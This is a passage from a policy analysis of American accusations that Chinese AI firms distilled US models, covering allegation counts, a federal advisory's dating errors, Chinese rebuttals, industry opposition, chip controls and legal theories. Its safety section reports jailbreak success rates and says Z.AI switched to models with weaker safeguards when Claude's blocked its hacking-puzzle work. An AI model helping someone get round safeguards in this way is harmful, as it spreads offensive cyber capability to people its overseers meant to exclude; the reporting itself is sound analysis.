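Every figure in the table comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, campaigns for chip controls and is the only party with the full logs. SCSP sympathises with the American case but describes the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They also imply a sharp rise in the exchanges attributed to Alibaba. The count in the June letter averages about 640,000 a day. Even if the September count includes all of those exchanges, it leaves at least 122 million for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its use after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to the company.

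An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the conversations it relayed, so it is unclear how many it trained on. Resellers also mix requests from different customers. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through accounts it otherwise attributes to Alibaba, so assigning each exchange to the right company must be difficult.

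None of this makes it likely that the campaigns are invented. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts on their own models, and the accusations include dates, account numbers and methods that the companies could contest. None of the six companies in the federal advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The effort could be serious even if the numbers are far too high, because DeepSeek needed only 800,000 samples to distil R1 into its smaller models, and Anthropic's count for Alibaba is nearly 190 times that.

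### Dates and names in the federal advisory

The advisory matters because it is the one detailed accusation that doesn't come from a company. It is also careless in places.

Its section on DeepSeek lists twelve American models that the company allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The original V3 came out in December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025. At most three of the twelve existed by then, all from OpenAI: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek could not have used the other nine to train the original V3 or R1.

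DeepSeek kept updating both models, however, and the later versions explain much of the list:

| Model on the list | Release date | Next R1 or V3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August |
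| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, the same day |

Six days is hardly enough time to collect Claude Sonnet 4's answers, train on them and release a model, so that data more likely went into V3.1. Data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into V3.2, which came out on 1 December 2025. Later versions can therefore account for every model on the list only if the campaign continued into the autumn. Three of the models had not come out by "mid-2025" on any normal reading. The most charitable explanation is that the agencies used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models and got the end date wrong.

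The mistake affects one of the advisory's main points. The agencies say that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which predates the 2025 Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the advisory's list, so only the three older OpenAI models could be relevant. The list adds very little to the separate evidence that DeepSeek was using OpenAI's models at the time, including what Microsoft's researchers saw in 2024.

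MiniMax's entry has a similar problem. The advisory says the company used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model. M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the agencies must mean a later version of M2.

Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone run, modify and sell the model, and it doesn't forbid training another model on its outputs. Moonshot could download it without opening an account, so it had no need for a false one. Using it was not unauthorised distillation, and it doesn't belong on a list of things extracted from American companies. The list also includes one Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under Google's nickname for it, "Nano Banana". These errors suggest that nobody checked the list very closely, but they don't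 clear Moonshot of the more serious charge that it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

The agencies claim only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of the conduct is different from directing it, and that the agencies hedged even the claim of awareness. Awareness also shows little, since US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July 2026 and Beijing therefore certainly knew of the allegations by September. A House committee report in April went much further and called the conduct "state-adjacent, and strategically directed", according to ASIS International. The three agencies, which are better placed to know, did not repeat that claim.

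### Do distilled models lose their safety measures?

Chinese models have often done badly in safety tests. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

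A year later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a Z.AI model that can find software flaws and build working attacks on them without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were comparing a competitor's model with their own company's. CAISI had separately assessed GLM-5.3 that month and also rated its hacking ability very highly among open-weight models.

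It is harder to show that distillation is to blame. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried an automated jailbreak on the original R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and it worked every time. It also worked 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from Meta, and 86% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview. Weak safeguards were common in early 2025, including in a model that DeepSeek is accused of copying. A developer can also add safety training after distilling. How much it adds depends on how much time and money it decides to spend, and has little to do with where the training data came from.

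Z.AI is the best example of a direct link. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.AI turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles and had another American developer's best model solve them, using Claude Opus 4.6 mostly to grade the answers. Z.AI had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so its employees switched to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. On this account, distillation did spread a dangerous skill, through American models whose safeguards did not stop them from demonstrating it.

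Safeguards on the teacher model may not be enough to keep a distilled model safe. Anthropic says its own experiments show that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training data hardly mentions those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) lists the lack of safeguards in distilled models as one of Anthropic's two reasons for fighting unauthorised distillation.

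Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. Moonshot has been accused of large-scale distillation, so its decision to give up some capability for safety does not fit the claim that such companies simply strip out protections. Removing the data also suits an open-weight model, because users can easily train it to stop refusing requests but would have to put the missing knowledge back. Yet the model kept most of its hacking ability, roughly as one would expect if general reasoning carries over as Anthropic says.

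### Military and police use

There is good evidence that Chinese state bodies use the accused companies' models. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, has documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek, according to Just Security. US officials have said DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. SCSP finds documented state use or research involving DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

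Anthropic gives more specific examples from the customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of one person's movements using footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Engineers building a system for a city police force made a tool that checks people's movements against police records by national ID number. These examples are disturbing but weak evidence about distillation. If Anthropic is right, the users had chosen Chinese models and got an American one, so the problem was unauthorised access to Claude itself.

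Nobody has shown publicly how much distillation adds to Chinese military capability. That would require tracing a particular ability from an American model into a Chinese one, and then into a system where it made a difference. SCSP sets out this route in a diagram but says the diagram does not trace the chain for every model. The Chinese military could also use an open-weight model developed without distillation, including an American one. The argument is strongest for abilities that no open-weight model yet has, because distillation could give the military something it can't download.

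The US government has so far treated the military concern as one consideration among several. It nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for supporting China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). It held off because President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and the White House did not want a new quarrel beforehand.

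## The Chinese government's case

The Chinese government denies both that its companies stole American AI technology and that distillation is wrong. It sees American export controls as an attempt to hold back a competitor, and it claims the right to decide which of its own technology and companies may leave China. The foreign ministry usually states this position in a sentence or two at press conferences. The commerce ministry makes most of the detailed arguments in longer written answers.

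### Distillation as a normal technique

China's first replies were short. On 24 April, the day after the Kratsios memo, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American claims a "slanderous smear", according to AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander" and said China attached great importance to intellectual property, according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

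China's Ministry of Commerce offered substantive arguments on 27 July, eleven days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, when American officials were already threatening sanctions. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the Americans had ignored the "extremely short interval" between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. The implication is that Chinese developers had no time to copy the American models. The spokesperson added that some Chinese models already led the world, and credited years of basic research.

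The timing argument works against some specific accusations, such as that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4 within six days. But a developer that collects answers continuously always has some from slightly older models. Anthropic also dates Moonshot's largest campaign to May through July, which overlaps with the last months of work on K3.

The Chinese government made its fullest statement on 9 September, when the Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory from the three American security agencies. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) describes distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It says the method makes better use of human knowledge and helps developing countries catch up. It also accuses the United States of double standards, saying that American companies have disclosed in their own research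 reports that they distil Chinese models on a large scale.

That last claim is partly right. Nvidia, for example, trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are complaining about distillation without permission. Chinese developers have not always allowed it either. Alibaba's 2023 licence for its first open-weight Qwen models forbade using their output to improve other large language models.

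The ministry responds to the question of permission by attacking the terms of use themselves. It says some American companies abuse a dominant position by subjecting users to unfair terms (literally "overlord clauses" in Chinese), such as broad geographic restrictions. It argues that AI resources should be open to everyone on fair terms, and that a handful of companies are keeping them for themselves.

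A Chinese developer cannot get legitimate access to Claude at any price, and it is at least arguable that a company with a product this important should not refuse a whole country. But Anthropic's terms against training a competing model are a separate restriction, which applies to American customers too and would still apply if Anthropic opened an office in Beijing. China also restricts access, since its internet censors block ChatGPT.

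### Can both defences be true?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the July statement and noticed a tension in it. The ministry flatly denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, but also argues that distillation is widespread in both countries.

These two claims are compatible, since someone can deny doing something and also argue that it isn't a crime. But Chinese researchers have openly published accounts of their own distillation, which weakens the denial. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and its report in AsiaOne describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In another paper, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University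 and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of programming agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model.

Published research of this kind rules out a blanket denial that Chinese companies distil American models, but it does not prove the American allegations, which involve thousands of fraudulent accounts. The Chinese government could still defend a narrower claim that Chinese companies distil American models as others do, but not on the scale or by the methods that the Americans allege.

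After the US advisory on distillation in September, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a model on answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, warned that too much distillation could stifle original innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

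The accused companies have mostly left the government to argue their case. DeepSeek did respond to the earliest accusation in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said it had trained the underlying base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and had not deliberately added text from other models. It conceded that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model might have learned from them indirectly. This could reasonably explain some similarities to ChatGPT, since the web contained a lot of ChatGPT's writing by then, but it has no bearing on the 2026 allegations about Claude accounts.

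### The Chengdu talks

Chinese officials were more accommodating in private, by the American account. US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and raised the collection of outputs from leading American models. Three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters the Americans had warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft.

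The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique for developing AI. It said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from one US official. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, answered questions about it.

If the account is accurate, the two governments are closer than their public statements suggest, because both accept that some ways of obtaining a model's outputs could be theft. The offer still commits China to very little, since Chinese officials would presumably decide what counts as theft, and their commerce ministry said publicly that same month that the accusations lacked any actual evidence. The offer could be tested on a case involving an obvious crime, such as the stolen payment cards that Anthropic says some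 resellers used. China could prosecute those resellers without conceding anything about distillation.

### What Chinese policy says about distillation

The Chinese government encourages distillation. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package called "AI+Manufacturing", which includes guidance supporting the training, fine-tuning and distillation of models. According to Reuters, the purpose is to make AI cheaper and easier to use across Chinese industry.

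To spot faulty parts or schedule repairs, a factory needs only a small model that is good at a few tasks, and that model could be distilled from a larger Chinese one.

Reuters found that Chinese government documents do not tell companies to distil American models. This counts against the strongest American claim, the House committee report's description of the conduct as "strategically directed". But officials could give such instructions privately, or may not need to give them. A Chinese developer that is short of chips has good commercial reasons to use the best teacher model it can access, and the Chinese government, which praises distillation without mentioning permission, gives it no reason to stop.

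### "Overstretching" national security

Chinese officials use much the same language about chip controls, sanctions and distillation. They say the United States calls ordinary commercial competition a national security problem and uses state power to win. In the September statement, for example, they objected to American security agencies issuing the advisory at all, saying this tied national security to the interests of particular companies. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai made a related argument, describing the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

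China's complaint grew during the autumn as the US imposed more measures. The US government had recently sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged trade-secret theft when, in October, it ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and said that Chinese AI companies obeyed the laws of the countries they operated in, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

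BIS then released its rule on remote access on 16 November. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS cited a high risk that the chips will end up in China. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun called this "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its own rules to other countries' business. The commerce ministry added that the rule broke with what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times.

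Some American behaviour fits the Chinese description. Supporters of the chip controls say openly that they want to preserve an American lead. The Trump administration licenses sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and delayed blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid upsetting a summit, which suggests that it will trade security measures for other goals. None of this shows that the security concern is invented. The commerce ministry's July and September statements do not mention the Chinese military's contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. A chip or a model can be both a commercial and a military product, so a dispute over either can be about both competition and security.

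### China's own restrictions

China also has export controls, and some of them closely resemble the American ones. The most important cover rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China dominates their processing. The Chinese government defends these controls in terms that BIS could use for its own chip controls. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, it maintained that they were lawful and said that it reviewed applications, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

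China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction is especially hard to reconcile with its own export rules. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that China soon suspended controls on rare earths and critical minerals until November 2026. The suspension covered this rule. Earlier rare-earth controls stayed in place and were still delaying Western supply chains for magnets and motors in May, according to The Next Web.

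China also limits what its companies may sell or buy. It ordered Meta to give up Manus. In 2025 it turned away imports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the United States was willing to sell, The Star reported in *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

China's best defence is reciprocity. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, allows the government to take matching measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China. On this view, China would rather nobody had such controls, but it won't give up its own while the United States keeps adding more. The order of events gives this some support. The American chip controls date from 2022, and The Next Web describes China's rare-earth controls of 2025 as retaliation for American tariffs. China can also point to a precedent for the Manus order. In 2020 a Chinese company sold the dating app Grindr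 after American officials objected to its ownership on security grounds.

Reciprocity has limits, though, because controls that retaliate against the United States also hurt countries that did nothing to provoke them. Japan, which faces Chinese export controls, has made a similar complaint. *APEC live* (2026) reports that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, criticised "arbitrary" export curbs during a visit to China in November.

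China needs a different defence for refusing the H20, because it had been demanding the chip and so cannot plausibly call the refusal retaliation. It could say that declining to buy something is different from refusing to sell it, and that it is foolish to rely on a supplier whose government may cut you off. That is a good argument, but it would also justify the American order in October that civilian agencies not buy Chinese AI. The American order was narrower, since private companies could still use Chinese AI.

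The charge that China applies double standards is mostly fair when Chinese officials argue from principle, as they usually do. They say that controls damage supply chains and that technology should be open to everyone, but both objections also apply to China. The charge is weaker for AI models, because American companies can download Kimi or DeepSeek and build on them, while Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy access to Claude.

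### The Shenzhen summit

China had a good opportunity to press its case in November 2026, when it hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. President Xi Jinping spoke to business leaders on 18 November, two days after the new American chip rule. He complained mainly about protectionism in general and asked whether the region should "open doors or close doors" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). Xi also boasted of the large number of Chinese AI models, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). The next day he told fellow leaders that countries must keep technology development open, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (Associated Press, 2026).

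Xi and Trump then met for about an hour. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention distillation or chips. On AI, it reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks on American television afterwards. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two sides had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. He also said that the H200 remains the best chip China may buy, and spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it from China. The article mentions no discussion of distillation, and neither side announced any agreement on it. One of the presidents may still have raised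 it, since governments choose what to publish about such meetings.

China may have been in less of a hurry than its statements implied. Chip controls were also largely missing from the Beijing summit in May, partly because China felt less need for relief as it pushed for self-sufficiency, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). Both sides might also prefer to start with farm trade because it was simpler than AI or chips, said George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Distillation may come up instead in the government dialogue on AI that the two presidents have agreed to hold. In September, China's commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" in that dialogue and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished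 Chinese companies first.

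## The case against tighter restrictions, from researchers, businesses and chip sellers

Many Americans also oppose some of the restrictions, though few defend fake accounts or stolen payment cards. Their largest joint statement is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. By early August 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, a little late, OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), but Anthropic did not.

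### Distillation as ordinary competition

Companies have long studied their rivals' products and tried to make cheaper ones. The letter's signatories put distillation in "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". On this view, a customer who pays for a model's answers should be free to learn from them. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, goes further than the letter. Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reports that Tan "would do nothing" about Chinese distillers, despite calls for action from Silicon Valley companies and security experts, and that he suggested an "American distillation regime".

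The best evidence that American developers distil one another's models is Elon Musk's testimony on 30 April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk answered that AI companies generally did this, and when Savitt took that as a yes, Musk said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models to Train*. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) calls the practice common but "less and less accepted".

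Unless xAI had permission, this was probably unauthorised distillation under OpenAI's terms of use. Some of what Chinese companies allegedly took from Grok may therefore have come originally from OpenAI.

Musk's claim about the rest of the industry is much weaker evidence, because he had an obvious interest in making xAI's conduct sound normal. Most of the other documented cases involve a company's own models or a teacher model whose developer allows distillation. Meta trained its small Muse Glimmer models on its larger Muse Spark, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Thinking Machines, an American developer led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, began fine-tuning its Inkling model with synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. That step took a small fraction of the compute, and most of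 the rest went into reinforcement learning. These cases show that distillation is routine, but not that American companies routinely distil their rivals' closed models against the rivals' wishes.

Supporters of restrictions reply that deception and scale set the Chinese campaigns apart. Helen Toner, who leads the Georgetown research group CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators that distillation is "not inherently nefarious". She said in Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, that academics commonly distil companies' models and most people accept this as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. xAI's conduct also looks bad by that standard, but nothing in the reported testimony suggests that xAI opened thousands of accounts under false names or kept returning after OpenAI banned it.

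The reply is good, but it narrows the complaint to how the Chinese companies got the answers. If their campaigns were wrong because of the deception, a company that bought the answers openly would have done nothing worse than xAI apparently did. The letter's signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, but don't say whether breaking a provider's terms is unlawful. That omission helps explain how OpenAI could sign the same letter as startups that might like to train on its models.

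### The charge of hypocrisy

When Anthropic published its first accusations in February 2026, many people found them funny. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who wrote "How the turn tables", a line from the sitcom *The Office*. Five months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. It also faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. Musk, who testified about distillation himself about two months later, called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", as Just Security recounts.

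American developers can be wronged by distillation even if they have wronged others, but the charge of hypocrisy has a more serious version. Developers say that training on books and websites without permission is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. If a model may learn from a novelist's sentences without asking the novelist, it isn't obvious why another model may not learn from Claude's sentences without asking Anthropic. Developers object that distillation lets a rival undercut them with their own work, which is also what many authors say about AI.

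The usual answer is that the novelist published the book, whereas Anthropic's customers agreed to a contract. This distinction is fairly convincing for a web page that anyone may read, but weak for pirated books. Just Security also concedes that American developers often scraped the internet in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service. Courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work is lawful, but the contract argument alone doesn't show that the American companies are clearly in the right.

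Just Security has better replies. Authors can sue American developers in American courts, and those who sued Anthropic received a very large settlement. When Anthropic accused the three Chinese companies, it had not announced a lawsuit against them, and American prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China. More importantly, Just Security argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping advanced AI out of the Chinese military, regardless of how American companies obtained their training data.

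The security case holds up against the charge of hypocrisy, but only if its supporters drop the claim that the American companies deserve protection as wronged owners. A government acting on security grounds should care most about dangerous abilities and military users, and much less about whether Anthropic loses customers to a cheaper model.

The hypocrisy argument does little to help the Chinese developers either, since they also train on text from the web. The people who wrote that text can make the argument with the least hypocrisy. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital sees this history as a reason for everyone to share more. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the firm points out that without training on the open web there would be "no leading AI at all".

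### Open research and cheap models

Advocates of open-weight models also worry that rules against distillation could catch models that developers built independently, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because published weights don't come with a list of their training data. A regulator who wanted to ban distilled models would have to trust an accusation, investigate the developer or ban every model from certain companies.

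A broad ban on Chinese models would hurt researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can inspect and retrain open-weight models, which providers of closed models usually don't allow. Much of the research on distillation depends on this access, and often uses Alibaba's Qwen models as students.

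Many businesses choose Chinese models over more powerful American ones, mainly because of price, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). The letter's signatories want companies to keep frontier models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. The investor Bill Gurley made a similar case for startups, which have little money and don't want to depend on one supplier. He also sees a future for American open models, writing that the open frontier is "no longer just a Chinese story", as Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also doubts that restricting foreign open models would work, and wants the government to remove obstacles for American ones instead.

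Providers' own defences against distillation could also do harm. Toner warned that many of the ways a provider might block distillation would also flag legitimate customers. She worried that a narrow focus on distillation could draw attention away from hackers and disloyal employees, who can steal what distillation can't provide, such as model weights. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to ask how much distillation adds to the threat before they restrict models because of it.

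The Trump administration responds that controls can be narrow. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and objected only to the "large-scale, covert" kind, Axios reported. Anthropic, in its response to the letter, also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison.

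Narrow rules are possible. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would limit what American companies could send it, but wouldn't by itself stop them from downloading Kimi. The later stages of Just Security's plan are broader and, by its own account, would disrupt businesses and governments that have already built Chinese AI into their work. Bessent has also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. As Axios noted, there were no detailed safety standards for American models at the time, so nobody could tell how much such a rule would exclude.

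Even a complete ban on new downloads would leave existing copies running, though they would gradually fall behind as companies missed each new version. Companies could also lose access to new versions without any American restriction. Sequoia Capital cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, but they have announced no final policy.

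Sequoia Capital proposes letting American companies distil American models legally. At present a startup in San Francisco may train on Kimi's answers but not on Claude's, even if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude. Frontier developers would sell training rights to vetted companies in the United States and allied countries. The rights could cover models somewhat behind the frontier, with limits on volume, regular audits and no access to the most sensitive biological and hacking abilities. If developers refused to sell, the government could make selling these rights a condition of large federal contracts.

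Sequoia Capital's plan would fix an absurdity, but it would also let buyers publish the weights of the models they train. Chinese developers could then download those models and learn from them without using fake accounts. The plan might still be worthwhile for American startups, but it would do little to keep American AI capabilities from China.

### Who would profit

Nearly everyone in this argument has money at stake. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* says that for a few frontier developers "the model is the product", while for everyone else it is a cost or a building block. The letter's signatories include many companies of the second kind. DoorDash and Uber buy AI, so they benefit when it gets cheaper. Amazon and Microsoft can rent out the computers that run an open model, whoever made it, and Nvidia can sell the chips. Microsoft is also a major investor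 in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in both sides.

Meta has a more direct interest in light rules for open models, which would give it an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TechCentral.ie. Nolan notes that Meta's recent models have fallen short of those two companies' models. Sequoia Capital was an early investor in Reflection AI, one of the American open-model developers its essay praises, and has also invested in OpenAI.

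OpenAI and Anthropic have just as much to gain from the protection they ask for, since they lose revenue whenever a customer switches to a cheap Chinese model. David Sacks, who had accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, has warned that scrutiny of open-weight models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the companies were using "a China boogeyman" to protect their business model.

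Chamath Palihapitiya also thinks the companies could do more for themselves. According to a commenter's summary on his newsletter, he argues that strict identity checks and payment limits would eliminate the account farms, but that developers prefer lobbying because such checks would slow their sales. Another commenter objected that the abuse might simply move to resellers and hijacked accounts. That objection is fair, since Anthropic's accusations already include resellers and stolen credentials. But Palihapitiya is right that a developer loses customers through stricter checks and very little through a government crackdown.

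### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American chip controls "a failure" at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration. A week later he told investors that China already had AI, and that the remaining question was whether it would run on American platforms.

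Nvidia argues that the controls help to build the competitor the United States should most want to avoid: Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. The argument depends on software. AI developers write their programs with tools made for particular chips, and Nvidia's tools, called CUDA, have been in wide use for well over a decade. A Chinese developer who switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest a lot of code, and few would bother while they could buy Nvidia's. If the US government cuts them off, they have to switch. Huawei then gets their money, along with thousands of engineers finding the faults in its products, and can eventually sell the improved chips and software to other countries.

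Some officials in Washington have accepted this reasoning. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding its best chips. The Financial Times reported the next month that the remarks had offended Chinese leaders, and that regulators had then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

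Nvidia also says that Chinese sales pay for American research. In the financial year to January 2025, it took in about $17 billion from China and Hong Kong, out of total sales of about $130 billion, and spent about $13 billion on research and development. But Nvidia has since done very well without the Chinese revenue. In the quarter to October 2025, it had record sales of $57 billion and sold hardly any H20 chips. Losing China costs Nvidia's shareholders a great deal of money, but it is hard to believe that it leaves the company short of money for research.

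The dependence argument is stronger, but China can use the chips as soon as they arrive, whereas the United States benefits from China's dependence only until Huawei or another Chinese company offers a good enough substitute. Just Security notes that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that China's lack of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. If he is right, selling the chips gives up a large advantage now for a smaller one that may not last.

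The Chinese government also has to go along with the plan, but it refused the H20, and orders for the better H200 have been scarce, which suggests that it is determined not to. Nvidia's defenders can reply that China would have stayed a contented customer without the controls. That is possible, but the Chinese government set ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the main controls began, so the controls probably sped up a policy that it would have pursued anyway.

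But China's best developers still seem to want Nvidia's chips. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and used others in Thailand, according to Asia Times. If the allegations are right, nearly four years of export controls had not ended Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia, as the company says the controls do.

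## Whether unauthorised distillation breaks the law

No American statute mentions distillation. A company or prosecutor taking a Chinese developer to court over it would have to use contract, copyright, trade secret and computer hacking laws. These laws fit the alleged use of false accounts and stolen payment cards fairly well, but they fit the training itself badly, and the training is the American companies' main complaint.

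### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their standard terms. Under that law, they would have to prove that they had a contract with the Chinese developer, that they met their own obligations under it, and that the developer's breach cost them money.

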